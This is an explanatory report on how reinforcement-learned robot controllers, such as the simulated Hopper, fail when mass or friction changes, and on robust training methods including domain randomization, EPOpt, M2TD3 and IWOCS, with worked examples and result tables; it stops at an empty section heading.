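# Robustness of reinforcement-learned policies to unforeseen changes in dynamics, and adversarial soft actor-critic

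## Policies, dynamics and the soft actor-critic algorithm

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the sum of later rewards. Researchers use the method for legged robots, robot hands and vehicles, and they often train in simulation, where falls do no damage and experience accumulates quickly. But training fits the controller to the simulator's physics. Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues showed in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment* (2021) that the same controller can do much worse with a heavier body or on a smoother floor. They proposed adversarial soft actor-critic, which alters a standard learning algorithm so that the finished controller better tolerates physical changes that nobody specified in advance. Nearly all the remedies other groups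 have tried build on the same few definitions.

### States, actions and returns in the Hopper

Gymnasium's *Hopper*, a task from a public library of simulated environments, makes the definitions concrete. The Hopper is a flat, two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and one foot, and the task is to hop forward. Its state s is a list of eleven numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of three joints, and six velocities. An action a is a list of three torques, each between −1 and 1, which motors apply at the joints. The simulator then advances by 0.008 seconds and returns the next state s′ together with a reward:

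r = 1 + (forward speed in metres per second) − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torques)

The 1 is a bonus for staying up. An episode ends early if the torso drops below 0.7 metres or tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Otherwise it runs for 1,000 steps, which is eight seconds of hopping. The torque penalty is at most 0.003 per step, so the score depends almost entirely on staying up and moving fast. A total of 3,000 over a full episode corresponds to an average speed of two metres per second.

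The dynamics are the rule p(s′|s,a) that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Stanton and colleagues write this rule as a function f(s,a) plus noise. In the Hopper the noise is zero, because its physics simulator, MuJoCo, is deterministic. The only randomness comes from small variations in the starting pose and from the controller's choices. Body mass, friction and gravity are constants inside p, and the state, which has eleven numbers, does not include them.

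A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, dynamics, rewards, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A policy π(a|s) is the learned rule that maps the current state to a distribution over actions. Its return is the sum of rewards over an episode. During training, algorithms usually multiply each reward by a factor γ for every step of delay, which gives the discounted return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … Stanton and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps ahead, or 0.8 seconds for the Hopper, counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. The scores in the thousands that papers report for these robots are undiscounted. A steady reward of 3 per step adds up to 3,000 over a full episode, but its discounted return could never exceed 300.

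### The one-step target

To improve a policy, an algorithm needs an estimate of how good each action is. Let Q(s,a) be the expected discounted return after taking action a in state s and following π from then on:

Q(s,a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …], starting from s₀ = s and a₀ = a

Every term after the first contains a factor γ, and taking that factor outside gives

Q(s,a) = E[r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)]

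The inner bracket is the return from the next step onward, and its expected value is Q at the next state and action. The result is the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[Q(s′,a′)], where s′ ∼ p(·|s,a) and a′ ∼ π(·|s′)

The critic is a neural network that approximates Q, and the right-hand side gives it a training target that requires one step of experience instead of a whole episode. Suppose the Hopper earns a reward of 3 and the critic's estimate at the next state is 250. The target is then 3 + 0.99 × 250 = 250.5. If the critic's estimate for the original state and action was 240, training raises it. Although each target includes another estimate from a critic, it also includes a real reward. When the states and actions are few enough to list in a table, repeating the update brings the estimates to the true Q, but this is not guaranteed for neural networks with continuous states and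 actions.

The dynamics enter the sampled target explicitly only through the next state s′, so adversarial soft actor-critic displaces s′ during training.

### How soft actor-critic learns

Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains a critic and a policy, called the "actor", together. Modern implementations follow the form that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) set out in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*. In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) still describe SAC as one of the most widely adopted algorithms in deep reinforcement learning.

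"Soft" refers to an extra reward for randomness. The entropy of a policy in state s, H(π(·|s)) = −E[log π(a|s)], is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions and low when it nearly always picks the same one. SAC maximises

E[Σ γᵗ (r(sₜ,aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)))]

where the coefficient α, called the temperature, sets the worth of randomness relative to reward. At α = 0 the ordinary objective returns. Haarnoja and colleagues report that the entropy term widens exploration and speeds up learning; whether it also protects a policy against changed physics is a question with a theory of its own.

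SAC stores every transition (s, a, r, s′) in a buffer and trains on random batches from it, so one step of experience can serve many updates. Stanton and colleagues used a buffer of a million transitions and batches of 100. The one-step target makes this reuse valid. Kleuker and colleagues explain that the transitions may come from any policy, because the current policy enters the target only through the next action a′, which the algorithm samples afresh. The stored s′, however, depends on the dynamics in force when the robot moved. A critic trained on data from the nominal environment, the one with unchanged physics, therefore estimates returns under nominal dynamics, however varied the policies that filled the buffer.

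For each stored transition, SAC draws a′ from the current policy at s′ and computes the target

y = r + γ (min(Q̄₁(s′,a′), Q̄₂(s′,a′)) − α log π(a′|s′))

The critic loss is the average of (Q(s,a) − y)² over the batch. The term with α is the entropy bonus at the next state. If the Hopper has just fallen, there are no future rewards, so the target y is r.

The bars in the formula mark target networks, which are slow copies of the critics. If y came straight from the critic under training, every update would also shift the value at which the update aims. SAC avoids this by moving the copy a small fraction τ of the way towards the critic after each update:

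θ̄ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ̄

Here θ denotes the critic's weights and θ̄ the weights of its copy. Stanton and colleagues used τ = 0.005, so the copy trails the critic by roughly 200 updates.

SAC uses two critics because a single critic tends to overestimate the value of the policy's actions. Training steers the policy towards actions with high estimates, including those the critic overrates by mistake, and the error feeds into later targets. SAC trains the two critics independently and uses the smaller estimate, so an action scores highly only if both critics rate it highly. Haarnoja and colleagues could train a 21-dimensional humanoid with one critic, but found that two sped up learning significantly, especially on harder tasks. However, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* that adversarial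 training can make the critics' estimates diverge widely, which makes the smaller estimate persistently too low. SAC has five networks in total: a policy, two critics and two target networks (*SACn*, 2025).

The policy has its own loss:

L(π) = E[α log π(a|s) − Q(s,a)], with s from the buffer and a ∼ π(·|s)

Here Q is again the smaller of the two critics' estimates. Lowering this loss moves probability towards actions with a high estimated return, while the logarithm penalises concentrating it on one action. If the policy could be any distribution, the loss would be lowest when the probabilities were proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α). At α = 0.2, the value that Stanton and colleagues used, an action whose estimated return is one unit higher than another's would be about 150 times as likely. In practice the policy is often a Gaussian, a bell curve whose centre and width come from the network.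 SAC computes each sampled action as a smooth function of the network's output and a separate random number, so it can calculate how a small change in the policy's weights would change the critic's estimate.

Choosing α by hand is awkward because the right value depends on the scale of the rewards. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore added a rule that raises α when the policy's average entropy falls below a target and lowers it when the entropy rises above it. Stanton and colleagues kept α fixed instead.

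### What can change at deployment

A policy that performs well in training can be disrupted in several ways once it is in use. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) distinguish disruptions to the agent's observations, the effects of its actions, and the environment itself in *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark of more than sixty tasks. In the Hopper, a faulty sensor might report a tilt of 0.1 radians while the torso is upright, and the policy would correct a lean that does not exist. A worn motor might deliver a torque of 0.6 when the policy's output was 0.8. Or the floor might become smoother, so that the foot slides even though the sensors and motors work perfectly.

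This report is about changes in an environment's dynamics, usually called dynamics shift. Under dynamics shift, the transition rule p at deployment differs from the rule p₀ of the nominal environment.

Sensor faults call for different treatment because a disturbed observation changes neither the true state nor the dynamics (Kuang, Lu and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization*). An adversary can also disturb the state itself, and the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) distinguishes two ways of doing this by their timing. The adversary can modify the current state just before the action takes effect, so that the policy has chosen the action without information about the precise state it acts in. It can instead modify the next state, in which case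 the policy has full information about its current state when it chooses an action, then chooses the following action from the modified state.

The distinction between actions and dynamics is less clear. A Hopper whose motors always deliver three quarters of the requested torque is mathematically a Hopper with different dynamics p. Researchers therefore sometimes disturb the actions in training as a substitute for changes in dynamics that they cannot model, as Kuang and colleagues mention.

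### The worst case and the uncertainty set

Let J(π,p) be the expected discounted return of policy π under dynamics p. Ordinary training maximises J(π,p₀). Robust training starts instead from an uncertainty set P, a collection of dynamics that the policy should withstand, and looks for

max over π of (min over p in P of J(π,p))

For each policy, the inner minimum finds the dynamics in P under which that policy does worst. The outer maximum then selects the policy with the best worst-case result.

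An average-case objective would assign a probability to each member of P and maximise the mean return, which can favour a different policy from the worst-case objective. Suppose the floor may be rough, normal or smooth, and that policy A's returns on these floors are 3,400, 3,500 and 900, while policy B's are 2,400, 2,500 and 2,200. If the floors are equally likely, A has the higher average, 2,600 against about 2,370, but B has the higher worst-case return, 2,200 against 900. Which criterion to prefer depends on how serious a bad episode is, so someone who can pick the robot up and start again may reasonably choose A.

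The max-min problem also describes a zero-sum game. One player chooses the policy, and an adversary, whose reward is the negative of the first player's, chooses the dynamics. Wu and colleagues note that when there are finitely many states and actions, the game has an equilibrium in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, and it then makes no difference who commits first. This result does not cover neural networks for continuous control, and training two such networks against each other is often unstable.

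A policy that solves the max-min problem is guaranteed to earn at least the minimum return over P for every p in P. It has no guarantee for dynamics outside P, so the choice of P matters. One can define P by ranges for physical parameters, such as friction between half and twice its nominal value. One can also include every p within some distance ε of p₀, which avoids naming the parameters but still requires choosing a distance measure and ε. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, explain that optimising for the nominal model alone gives fragile policies, while optimising for all possible models gives overly pessimistic ones. As Kuang and colleagues observe, allowing all possible dynamics is useless, because if the world may respond to a torque in any way, no choice of torque is better than any other.

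Much of the theory adds an assumption called rectangularity, under which the adversary may choose the dynamics separately for every state and action. The worst case then fits into the Bellman equation one step at a time:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ min over p in P(s,a) of E[Q(s′,a′)]

Assuming a rectangular uncertainty set makes the problem tractable but less realistic. Such a set can include a floor that is slippery whenever the Hopper lands and rough whenever it pushes off. Real floors seldom behave like that, so a policy trained against the set may give up speed to guard against unlikely events.

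### Changing mass and friction in MuJoCo

Most experiments on dynamics shift in continuous control run in MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine for jointed bodies that touch their surroundings. Roboti LLC developed it, and Google DeepMind acquired it in October 2021 and released the source code in May 2022. According to MuJoCo's *Overview*, the software keeps two separate records during a simulation. The first describes the model, including masses and friction coefficients, and normally stays constant. A dynamics shift is a change to this record. The second holds everything that varies over time, such as positions and velocities.

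The test protocol of Stanton and colleagues follows earlier work on robots trained against an adversary. They train a policy in the nominal environment for three million steps, which for the Hopper is less than seven hours of simulated time, and then freeze it. They then run the frozen policy with either the mass of every body part or every friction coefficient multiplied by a constant c, where c = 1 gives the nominal physics and c = 0.5 in the friction test halves every coefficient. They repeat the test over many values of c and plot the return against c to get a robustness curve. Because training runs differ by chance, they repeat the whole procedure with ten random seeds.

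The constant applies to every surface. This matters because when two surfaces meet, MuJoCo by default uses the larger of their friction coefficients. Smoothing only the foot might therefore not make it slide more, whereas scaling the coefficients of both foot and floor scales the friction between them.

Stanton and colleagues liken the friction test to contacts that gradually wear smooth, and the mass test to a change in gravity. The comparison with gravity is loose, because a heavier body is also harder to accelerate, an effect that stronger gravity alone would not have. The mass test also multiplies every body part's mass by the same constant, so it doesn't cover cases such as a load strapped only to the torso.

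## Why a change in mass or friction can break a trained policy

A deployed policy responds to each state exactly as it did at the end of training. When mass or friction changes, the same actions have different effects than they did in training. Corrections can be too strong for a lighter body, and a foot can slip when friction is lower. Small errors can carry the robot into states it never visited in training. The policy may also be unable to detect the change from the current state alone.

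### Feedback tuned to one mass

Consider a cart of mass m that rolls without friction at velocity v, and a policy that has to stop it. In each time step dt the policy applies a force F, and the velocity becomes

v′ = v + (dt/m)F

Suppose the policy brakes in proportion to the speed, so that F = −kv. Substituting this gives

v′ = (1 − k·dt/m)v

Each step therefore multiplies the velocity by the same factor, 1 − k·dt/m. If training uses m = 1 and rewards low speed, the best choice is k·dt = 1, which makes the factor zero and stops the cart in one step. The table gives the factor for this policy and for a gentler one at several masses.

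| Mass | Factor with k·dt = 1 | Factor with k·dt = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.2 |
| 0.4 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

At half the training mass, the policy with k·dt = 1 reverses the cart's direction on every step without slowing it. At m = 0.4, each correction overshoots by more than the last, and after ten steps the cart is moving 58 times as fast as at the start. A cart of twice the training mass takes longer to stop. The cart comes to rest only if the factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires m to be greater than k·dt/2. The gentler policy therefore works for any mass above 0.3, while the policy that is perfect at m = 1 needs a mass above 0.5.

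This tolerance makes the policy slower to stop the cart. At m = 1 the gentler policy takes about five steps to remove 99 per cent of the speed, although one step could remove all of it. Braking becomes slower still as the range of masses that the policy must handle widens. For masses between 0.4 and 1, the best worst-case choice is k·dt = 0.57, which makes the factors at the two ends of the range equal in size and leaves at most 43 per cent of the speed after each step. If the range extends down to 0.1, the best choice is k·dt = 0.18, and a cart of mass 1 then keeps 82 per cent of its speed after each step.

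Simulated robots show a similar trade-off. In *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024), policies were compared on the Ant, a four-legged robot, with two uncertain physical parameters. The policy trained for the worst case scored about two and a half times as high in the worst case as the one trained for the average, but its average score was 14 per cent lower. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Packer, Gao and colleagues compared videos of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, after training on fixed and on varied physics. With more varied physics, the runner tended to develop a shorter, stiffer stride, which was slower but appeared to resist conditions that would trip a runner with a longer stride.

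### When a foot starts to slip

In the simplest model of friction, a floor can resist any force along its surface up to μN, where μ is the friction coefficient and N is the force pressing the foot down. Suppose the policy makes the foot push sideways with a force of 0.8N at each stride. The foot grips at both μ = 1.0 and μ = 0.9, and the motion is exactly the same. But at μ = 0.7 the floor can supply only 0.7N, so the foot slides. A policy's return can therefore stay level as friction falls and then drop abruptly, and a test at μ = 0.9 would not show how close the foot is to sliding.

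A lighter body can cause slipping on an unchanged floor. If the robot loses a fifth of its weight and the policy still produces the same sideways force, the ratio of that force to the force pressing the foot down rises from 0.8 to 1.0, which is the limit at μ = 1.0. A policy could keep a margin by pushing sideways with only 0.6 times the downward force, which would hold at μ = 0.7 but provide a quarter less thrust. Training at μ = 1.0 does not reward giving up that thrust.

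Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, tested the effect on a real four-legged robot. They trained one walking policy in simulation with a friction coefficient of 1.0 and another with coefficients drawn at random between 0.6 and 1.0. On a wet vinyl sheet, the robot fell in three of ten trials with the fixed-friction policy and in none of ten with the random-friction policy, although it slipped with both when walking backwards. On carpet, the two policies were almost indistinguishable. The samples are small enough that the difference in falls could be chance. If both policies were equally likely to fall, all three falls would still happen with the fixed-friction policy about one time in ten.

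Slipping also affects robot arms. In hardware tests of *PGDG* (2026), a method for training two-armed robots by imitation, unexpected slipping of the object was the main cause of failure across all tasks. The researchers attribute this to differences between simulation and reality in friction and in how materials deform. Their simulator treated a cardboard object as rigid, but real cardboard compresses and its edges round off, which lowered the effective friction and changed the direction of the contact forces.

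### Errors that lead to unfamiliar states

A slip doesn't always cause an immediate fall. It may leave the foot slightly out of place, so that the next action starts from a slightly unusual state. Let e be the robot's deviation from its usual motion, and suppose that the altered physics adds a small error ε at every step while the existing deviation grows or shrinks by a factor λ:

e′ = λe + ε

With λ = 0.9, the deviation never exceeds 10ε. With λ = 1.02, it reaches about 540ε after 125 steps, or one second in the Hopper. A change in mass can both introduce the error ε and alter λ, as it altered the factor in the braking example.

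A large enough deviation produces inputs unlike any in the training data. The policy network still outputs an action, but training has done little to make that action a good one. Because a Hopper episode ends when the torso tilts too far, training includes no practice at recovering from such tilts. The limited size of the replay buffer adds to the problem. In the experiments of Stanton and colleagues, the buffer held only the last third of each run by the end of training, so the clumsy early attempts were gone.

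Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, described the general problem as overfitting to a limited set of training scenarios, as when a simulated walker learns on carpet and must then cross ice. Naik and colleagues observed a comparable failure on slopes. A policy trained only on flat ground with fixed physics walked well on a flat surface in a facility that imitates lunar terrain, but on the side of an incline the robot fell within a couple of seconds in nine of ten trials. The policy trained with varied friction and body properties had not encountered slopes either, but it succeeded in some trials.

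If unfamiliar states are part of the problem, practice at recovering from mistakes should help, and some evidence suggests it does. Packer and colleagues noticed that HalfCheetah policies with a forward-leaning gait, which emerged under varied physics, could recover after the robot pitched onto its face. On all four real-world tasks in the *PGDG* experiments, policies whose training data included physically simulated recoveries beat policies whose data varied only spatially. The better policies still dropped objects that slipped, so the extra practice did not remove the mismatch in friction.

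### The same state under different physics

At v = 1, stopping the cart in one step requires a force of −1/dt if its mass is 1, but only −0.4/dt if its mass is 0.4. A policy whose only input is v must respond the same way in both cases. Training on many different masses can lead to a better compromise, such as the gentler braking above, but it cannot remove this limit.

Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, write the general form of the dynamics as p(s′|s,a,θ). The policy cannot observe the variable θ, which contains properties such as mass, friction, damping and motor strength.

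The recent past often contains the missing information. Rearranging the equation for the cart gives

m = F·dt/(v′ − v)

If dt = 1 and a force of −1 changes the velocity from 1 to −1.5, the mass must be 0.4. One transition is enough to identify the mass, but a policy without memory receives only the new velocity, −1.5, and brakes too hard again. Policies that infer the physics from recent experience can overcome this limit, though on a real robot they must handle noisy measurements and several unknown properties at once.

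*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) gives an extreme example from simulation. The researchers trained a humanoid policy with domain randomization, which means drawing the simulator's physical parameters from chosen ranges. They randomized joint damping and friction, but not stiffness. When they added a spring-like stiffness of 250 newton-metres per radian to the joints at test time and commanded a speed of 0.8 metres per second, the robot's speed was 0.00 metres per second. The added stiffness greatly changed the torques needed at familiar joint positions, and training with varied damping and friction had not prepared the policy for that.

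### How much performance falls

Packer and colleagues made one of the first systematic measurements. They gave each of six simulated tasks a fixed version, a random version with parameters drawn from ranges around the defaults, and an extreme version with parameters drawn from outside those ranges. The Hopper's friction coefficient was 0.8 in the fixed version, 0.5 to 1.1 in the random version, and either 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4 in the extreme version. Body density and motor power also varied. Success in the Hopper and HalfCheetah meant walking 20 metres.

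The table gives success rates for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that learns from fresh experience instead of a replay buffer. The last column is the geometric mean of the success rates in three tests on unfamiliar physics. Two of these used a policy trained on the fixed version, with one test on the random version and one on the extreme version. The third tested a policy trained on the random version on the extreme version.

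| Task | Trained and tested on fixed physics | Trained and tested on random physics | Tested on unfamiliar physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 85.5% | 39.7% | 10.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 96.6% | 95.0% | 38.5% |
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 100% | 100% | 86.2% |
| MountainCar (drive up a hill) | 100% | 84.1% | 90.2% |

Policies for CartPole and MountainCar still performed well. MountainCar's success rate was higher on unfamiliar physics than on random physics, probably because the extreme version included light cars with strong engines, which climb the hill easily. The Hopper did badly even when training and testing used the same ranges, so part of the difficulty was learning one policy for many bodies. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on fixed physics would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. We therefore can't use their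 results to estimate how often an ordinary change in physics would break a policy.

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) tested even larger changes in the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (*RRLS*). They trained policies on nominal physics with TD3, which resembles SAC but has a deterministic policy, and then tested them on a grid of masses and friction coefficients. The Hopper's average return over the grid was 733, and its worst-case return was 69. Staying upright for a full episode earns about 1,000, and a return of 69 suggests a fall within roughly half a second. But the grid was severe, because the torso's nominal mass is 3.53 and the test values ran from 0.1 to 3.0. Every torso was therefore lighter than the one in training, which is the dangerous direction in the braking example.

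Changes in the other direction reduced performance less in *Multi-Horizon Future Discovery for Physics-Informed Exploration* (2026), which compares ways of encouraging SAC to explore. After training policies on standard physics, the researchers multiplied gravity or mass by 1.5, or friction or damping by 2, in three simulated tasks. The policies kept on average between 69 and 82 per cent of their original return, depending on the exploration method. With the best method overall, a running robot scored slightly higher with the extra mass than without it. None of the tests made a body lighter or a floor smoother, which are the changes most likely to cause overshooting and slipping.

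A large multiplier can also produce a small absolute change. *RoboAda* (2026) multiplied the mass of objects in a simulated manipulation benchmark by 20 and their friction by 0.1, and the policy's success rate did not change. The median object weighed only 23 grams, so it still weighed less than half a kilogram after the change. Later tests needed mass multipliers of 100 and 200.

Robust Gymnasium can alter a robot's physics, but the results Gu and colleagues report with it do not show how an ordinary policy copes with unfamiliar physics. They tested plain PPO and SAC by adding noise to observations and actions, and performance fell quickly as the noise increased, especially when the policies had trained without it. Their tests with changing gravity, wind and body shape used another algorithm and included the changes during training.

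In a broader comparison, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested 6 standard and 14 robust algorithms under 220 disturbances, including changes in dynamics, faulty observations, altered actions and delays. Scores fell for both groups as the disturbances grew. On a normalized scale, where 0 and 100 are fixed reference returns for each task, the robust algorithms led by 10.3 points at the mildest level and by 5.1 at the most severe.

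Chen and colleagues then combined several disturbances in the Hopper and in a task where a robot arm pushes an object. Changed dynamics lowered scores more than any other single disturbance, and all the disturbances together cut scores to less than half their nominal level. The two algorithms tested were designed mainly to be robust to faulty observations, which may partly explain their weakness against changed dynamics. By contrast, a policy that controls two robot arms from camera images and written instructions kept 95 per cent of its performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 33 per cent when the images were blurred.

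## Training over a listed range of masses and frictions

Engineers often know which physical properties of a robot will vary, so they can list them, give each one a range, and train in simulators with values drawn from those ranges. Let ω stand for the listed parameters, such as floor friction and torso mass, and let Ω be the set of values they may take. J(π,ω) is the expected discounted return of policy π in a simulator with parameters ω. Some methods maximise the average of J(π,ω) over Ω, while others concentrate on the values of ω where the policy does worst.

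### Maximising the average return

Domain randomization maximises the average:

max over π of E[J(π,ω)], with ω drawn at random from Ω

The simulator draws a new ω at the start of each episode, and a standard algorithm such as SAC or PPO trains the policy on the resulting mixture. The policy does not receive ω as an input. *Humanoid SRL* (2026), which trains humanoid robots with extra limbs, uses typical ranges, multiplying body mass by 0.9 to 1.1, friction by 0.5 to 1.0, and motor strength by 0.95 to 1.05 in each episode.

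Randomizing dynamics during training can lower a policy's return even inside the listed ranges. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, trained PPO policies with uniformly randomized torso mass and friction, then tested them over the same ranges. Randomization raised the average return from 1,182 to 2,662 in Hopper but lowered it from 5,659 to 3,864 in HalfCheetah. Plain PPO did better in HalfCheetah even though it was trained only at a friction multiplier of 1 and the tests used multipliers from 0.1 to 0.9.

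Vinitsky and colleagues found that the randomized HalfCheetah policy did well at low friction and much worse elsewhere. An average-case objective permits this trade, but it doesn't fully explain the result, because plain PPO had a higher average over the same range. Training with randomization therefore failed to find a policy as good as plain PPO's, even by its own objective. The researchers also conclude that optimization difficulties were part of the cause. When they changed the friction range to 0.5–1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method in their comparison. An engineer has to choose a range that covers the expected changes but is still one the policy can be trained on successfully.

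### Training on the worst tenth

A compromise between the average and the worst case is to average only over the conditions in which the policy does worst. In the earlier example with three floors, policy A had the higher average overall, but policy B does better when each policy is averaged over its two worst floors, with 2,300 against 2,150 for A.

In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) applied this idea to simulated robots. Their objective is the average return over the fraction q of simulators in which the policy does worst, called the conditional value at risk. Setting q = 1 gives domain randomization, and as q approaches zero the objective approaches the worst-case return.

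Each iteration of EPOpt draws 240 sets of parameters and runs one episode with each. With q = 0.1, it updates the policy only on the 24 episodes with the lowest returns. The updates use trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that limits how much the policy can change at once. Each set of parameters gets only one episode, so some of the 24 will have low returns because of an unlucky start rather than difficult physics. Small values of q also made early training unstable, because the policy learned mostly from failures. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore began with all the episodes and reduced q later.

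In tests on a Hopper with torso masses from 3 to 9, TRPO policies trained at a single mass of 3, 6 or 9 fell over when the mass differed even slightly from the one used in training. The EPOpt policy, trained on masses drawn from a bell curve centred on 6, succeeded at almost every mass tested, with almost no loss of return. When four parameters varied, lowering q reduced the spread of returns and slightly reduced their mean.

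### M2TD3 and the worst parameters in the set

Tanabe, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method…*, went all the way to the minimum, taking Ω as the uncertainty set in the max-min problem. Their algorithm, M2TD3, extends TD3. The main difficulty is finding the worst ω, which changes as the policy improves. Testing every candidate in the simulator after each update would be far too slow, so M2TD3 gives the critic the parameters as an extra input:

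Q(s,a,ω) = r(s,a) + γ E[Q(s′,π(s′),ω)], where s′ ∼ p_ω(·|s,a)

An ordinary critic trained on many simulators averages their returns. A critic that also receives the simulator's friction and mass, written ω, can estimate how the same action would turn out with different friction. Its gradient with respect to ω gives the direction in which a small change in friction or mass would lower the return most. The policy receives only the state, so it can run on a robot whose friction nobody has measured.

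The same ω appears on both sides of the equation because the physics stays fixed throughout an episode, unlike in the rectangular model. To test whether this matters, Tanabe and colleagues compared a version of their method with M3DDPG, which assumes the worst parameters anew at every step. Both used the same simpler base algorithm, and the version with fixed physics had the better worst-case return on 17 of 19 tasks.

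At the start of each episode, M2TD3 draws ω and stores it with every transition. The critic learns from random batches of these transitions, as in SAC. At every second step, the algorithm estimates the policy's performance under a candidate ω̂ by averaging the critic's output over a batch of states:

J̃(π,ω̂) = average of Q(s,π(s),ω̂)

It then changes the policy's weights by a small step that raises J̃, and changes ω̂ by a small step that lowers it.

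Small gradient steps can converge where alternating best replies diverge. Suppose one player chooses x to maximise f(x,y) = y² − x² + 4xy and the other chooses y to minimise it. At x = y = 0, neither player can do better by moving alone. If they take turns playing the best reply, the first sets x = 2y and the second sets y = −2x, so starting from y = 1, y becomes −4, then 16, then −64. If both instead follow their gradients at the same time with a step size of 0.1, the distance from zero shrinks by about 11 per cent per step. M2TD3 has no such guarantee, because neural networks do not share this function's shape, which is concave in x and convex in y.

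A single estimate ω̂ of the worst parameters can also get stuck. In one HalfCheetah run, the worst friction value moved back and forth between 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0 during training. M2TD3 therefore keeps five candidates and trains the policy against the one with the lowest estimated return. If a candidate is too close to another or is seldom the worst, M2TD3 replaces it with a random one. After an initial period of uniform sampling, it runs new episodes with parameters near the candidates, favoring those that have recently been the worst. On a pendulum task, the worst-case return was 822 with five candidates, 577 with one, and 541 without the rule that replaces candidates that are seldom the worst.

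### How much the worst case improved

The 19 tasks came from six MuJoCo environments, with one to three varying parameters in each. Tanabe and colleagues trained every method ten times per task. They tested each policy at ten evenly spaced values of every parameter, or 1,000 combinations when there were three parameters, and ran 30 episodes per combination. The worst-case return is the lowest average return across the combinations. The table compares M2TD3 with domain randomization and plain TD3 trained on nominal physics.

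| Task and varied parameters | Worst: plain TD3 | Worst: domain randomization | Worst: M2TD3 | Average: domain randomization | Average: M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, friction 0.1–3.0 | 400 | 528 | 621 | 2,570 | 2,680 |
| Hopper, friction and torso mass | 210 | 468 | 533 | 1,890 | 2,510 |
| Walker (two legs), friction and torso mass | 280 | 2,310 | 3,140 | 4,540 | 4,720 |
| Inverted pendulum, pole mass 1–31 | 24 | 318 | 822 | 932 | 966 |
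| HalfCheetah, friction 0.1–4.0 | −340 | 3,190 | 3,140 | 5,930 | 3,890 |
| HalfCheetah, friction 0.1–3.0 | 30 | 6,760 | 5,270 | 8,110 | 6,000 |

Across the 19 tasks, M2TD3 had a better worst-case return than domain randomization on 13, and domain randomization had a better average return on 13. Some of the differences are small. On the first Hopper task, the gap between the methods was 93, while the standard error for domain randomization was 255. A return of 621 is well below the roughly 1,000 that the Hopper earns just by staying up, which suggests that it still fell at the worst friction.

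On HalfCheetah with the narrower friction range, domain randomization had a clearly better worst case than M2TD3, even though M2TD3 optimises the worst case. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that when performance varies little over the set, raising the average also raises the minimum, and the average is easier to optimise. They also tried a softer version, SoftM2TD3, which trains the policy on a weighted average of the five candidates. It had a better worst case than M2TD3 on nine of the 19 tasks, but did worse on both tasks with deliberately narrowed ranges.

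### Finding worst cases one at a time

Incremental Worst-Case Search (IWOCS), proposed in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, trains each new agent on fixed parameters instead of changing ones. It starts with a default policy trained by domain randomization and searches Ω for the parameters under which that policy performs worst. It then trains a new SAC agent in a simulator with those parameters, adds the agent to a collection, and searches for the collection's worst case. These steps repeat until the search finds nothing worse than the collection's own estimate or the training budget runs out.

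To choose an action, IWOCS follows the agent with the lowest estimate of its own return from the current state. An agent's critic can be badly wrong in states it wasn't trained on, so each agent also has a learned model of its own simulator. IWOCS ignores any agent whose model poorly predicted the latest state from the previous state and action. If this excludes every agent, the default policy acts.

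The published scores are scaled so that plain TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1 on each of 11 tasks. IWOCS averaged 1.88 in the worst case, against 0.70 for domain randomization. Much of IWOCS's average comes from the two Hopper tasks, where it scored 6.34 and 4.64. Its median score was 1.12. On one of the two Ant tasks it scored −0.27, worse than plain TD3. The researchers suspect that a simulated ant with almost no mass or friction moves too chaotically for SAC to learn from.

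IWOCS also uses the previous state and action in its check, information that M2TD3's policy lacks. A model will predict badly if the robot's mass or friction differs from its simulator's, so the check may help identify the robot's mass and friction, much as one transition was enough to identify the mass of the braking cart. The comparison does not separate this advantage from the benefit of training on one worst case at a time.

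### Changes that are not on the list

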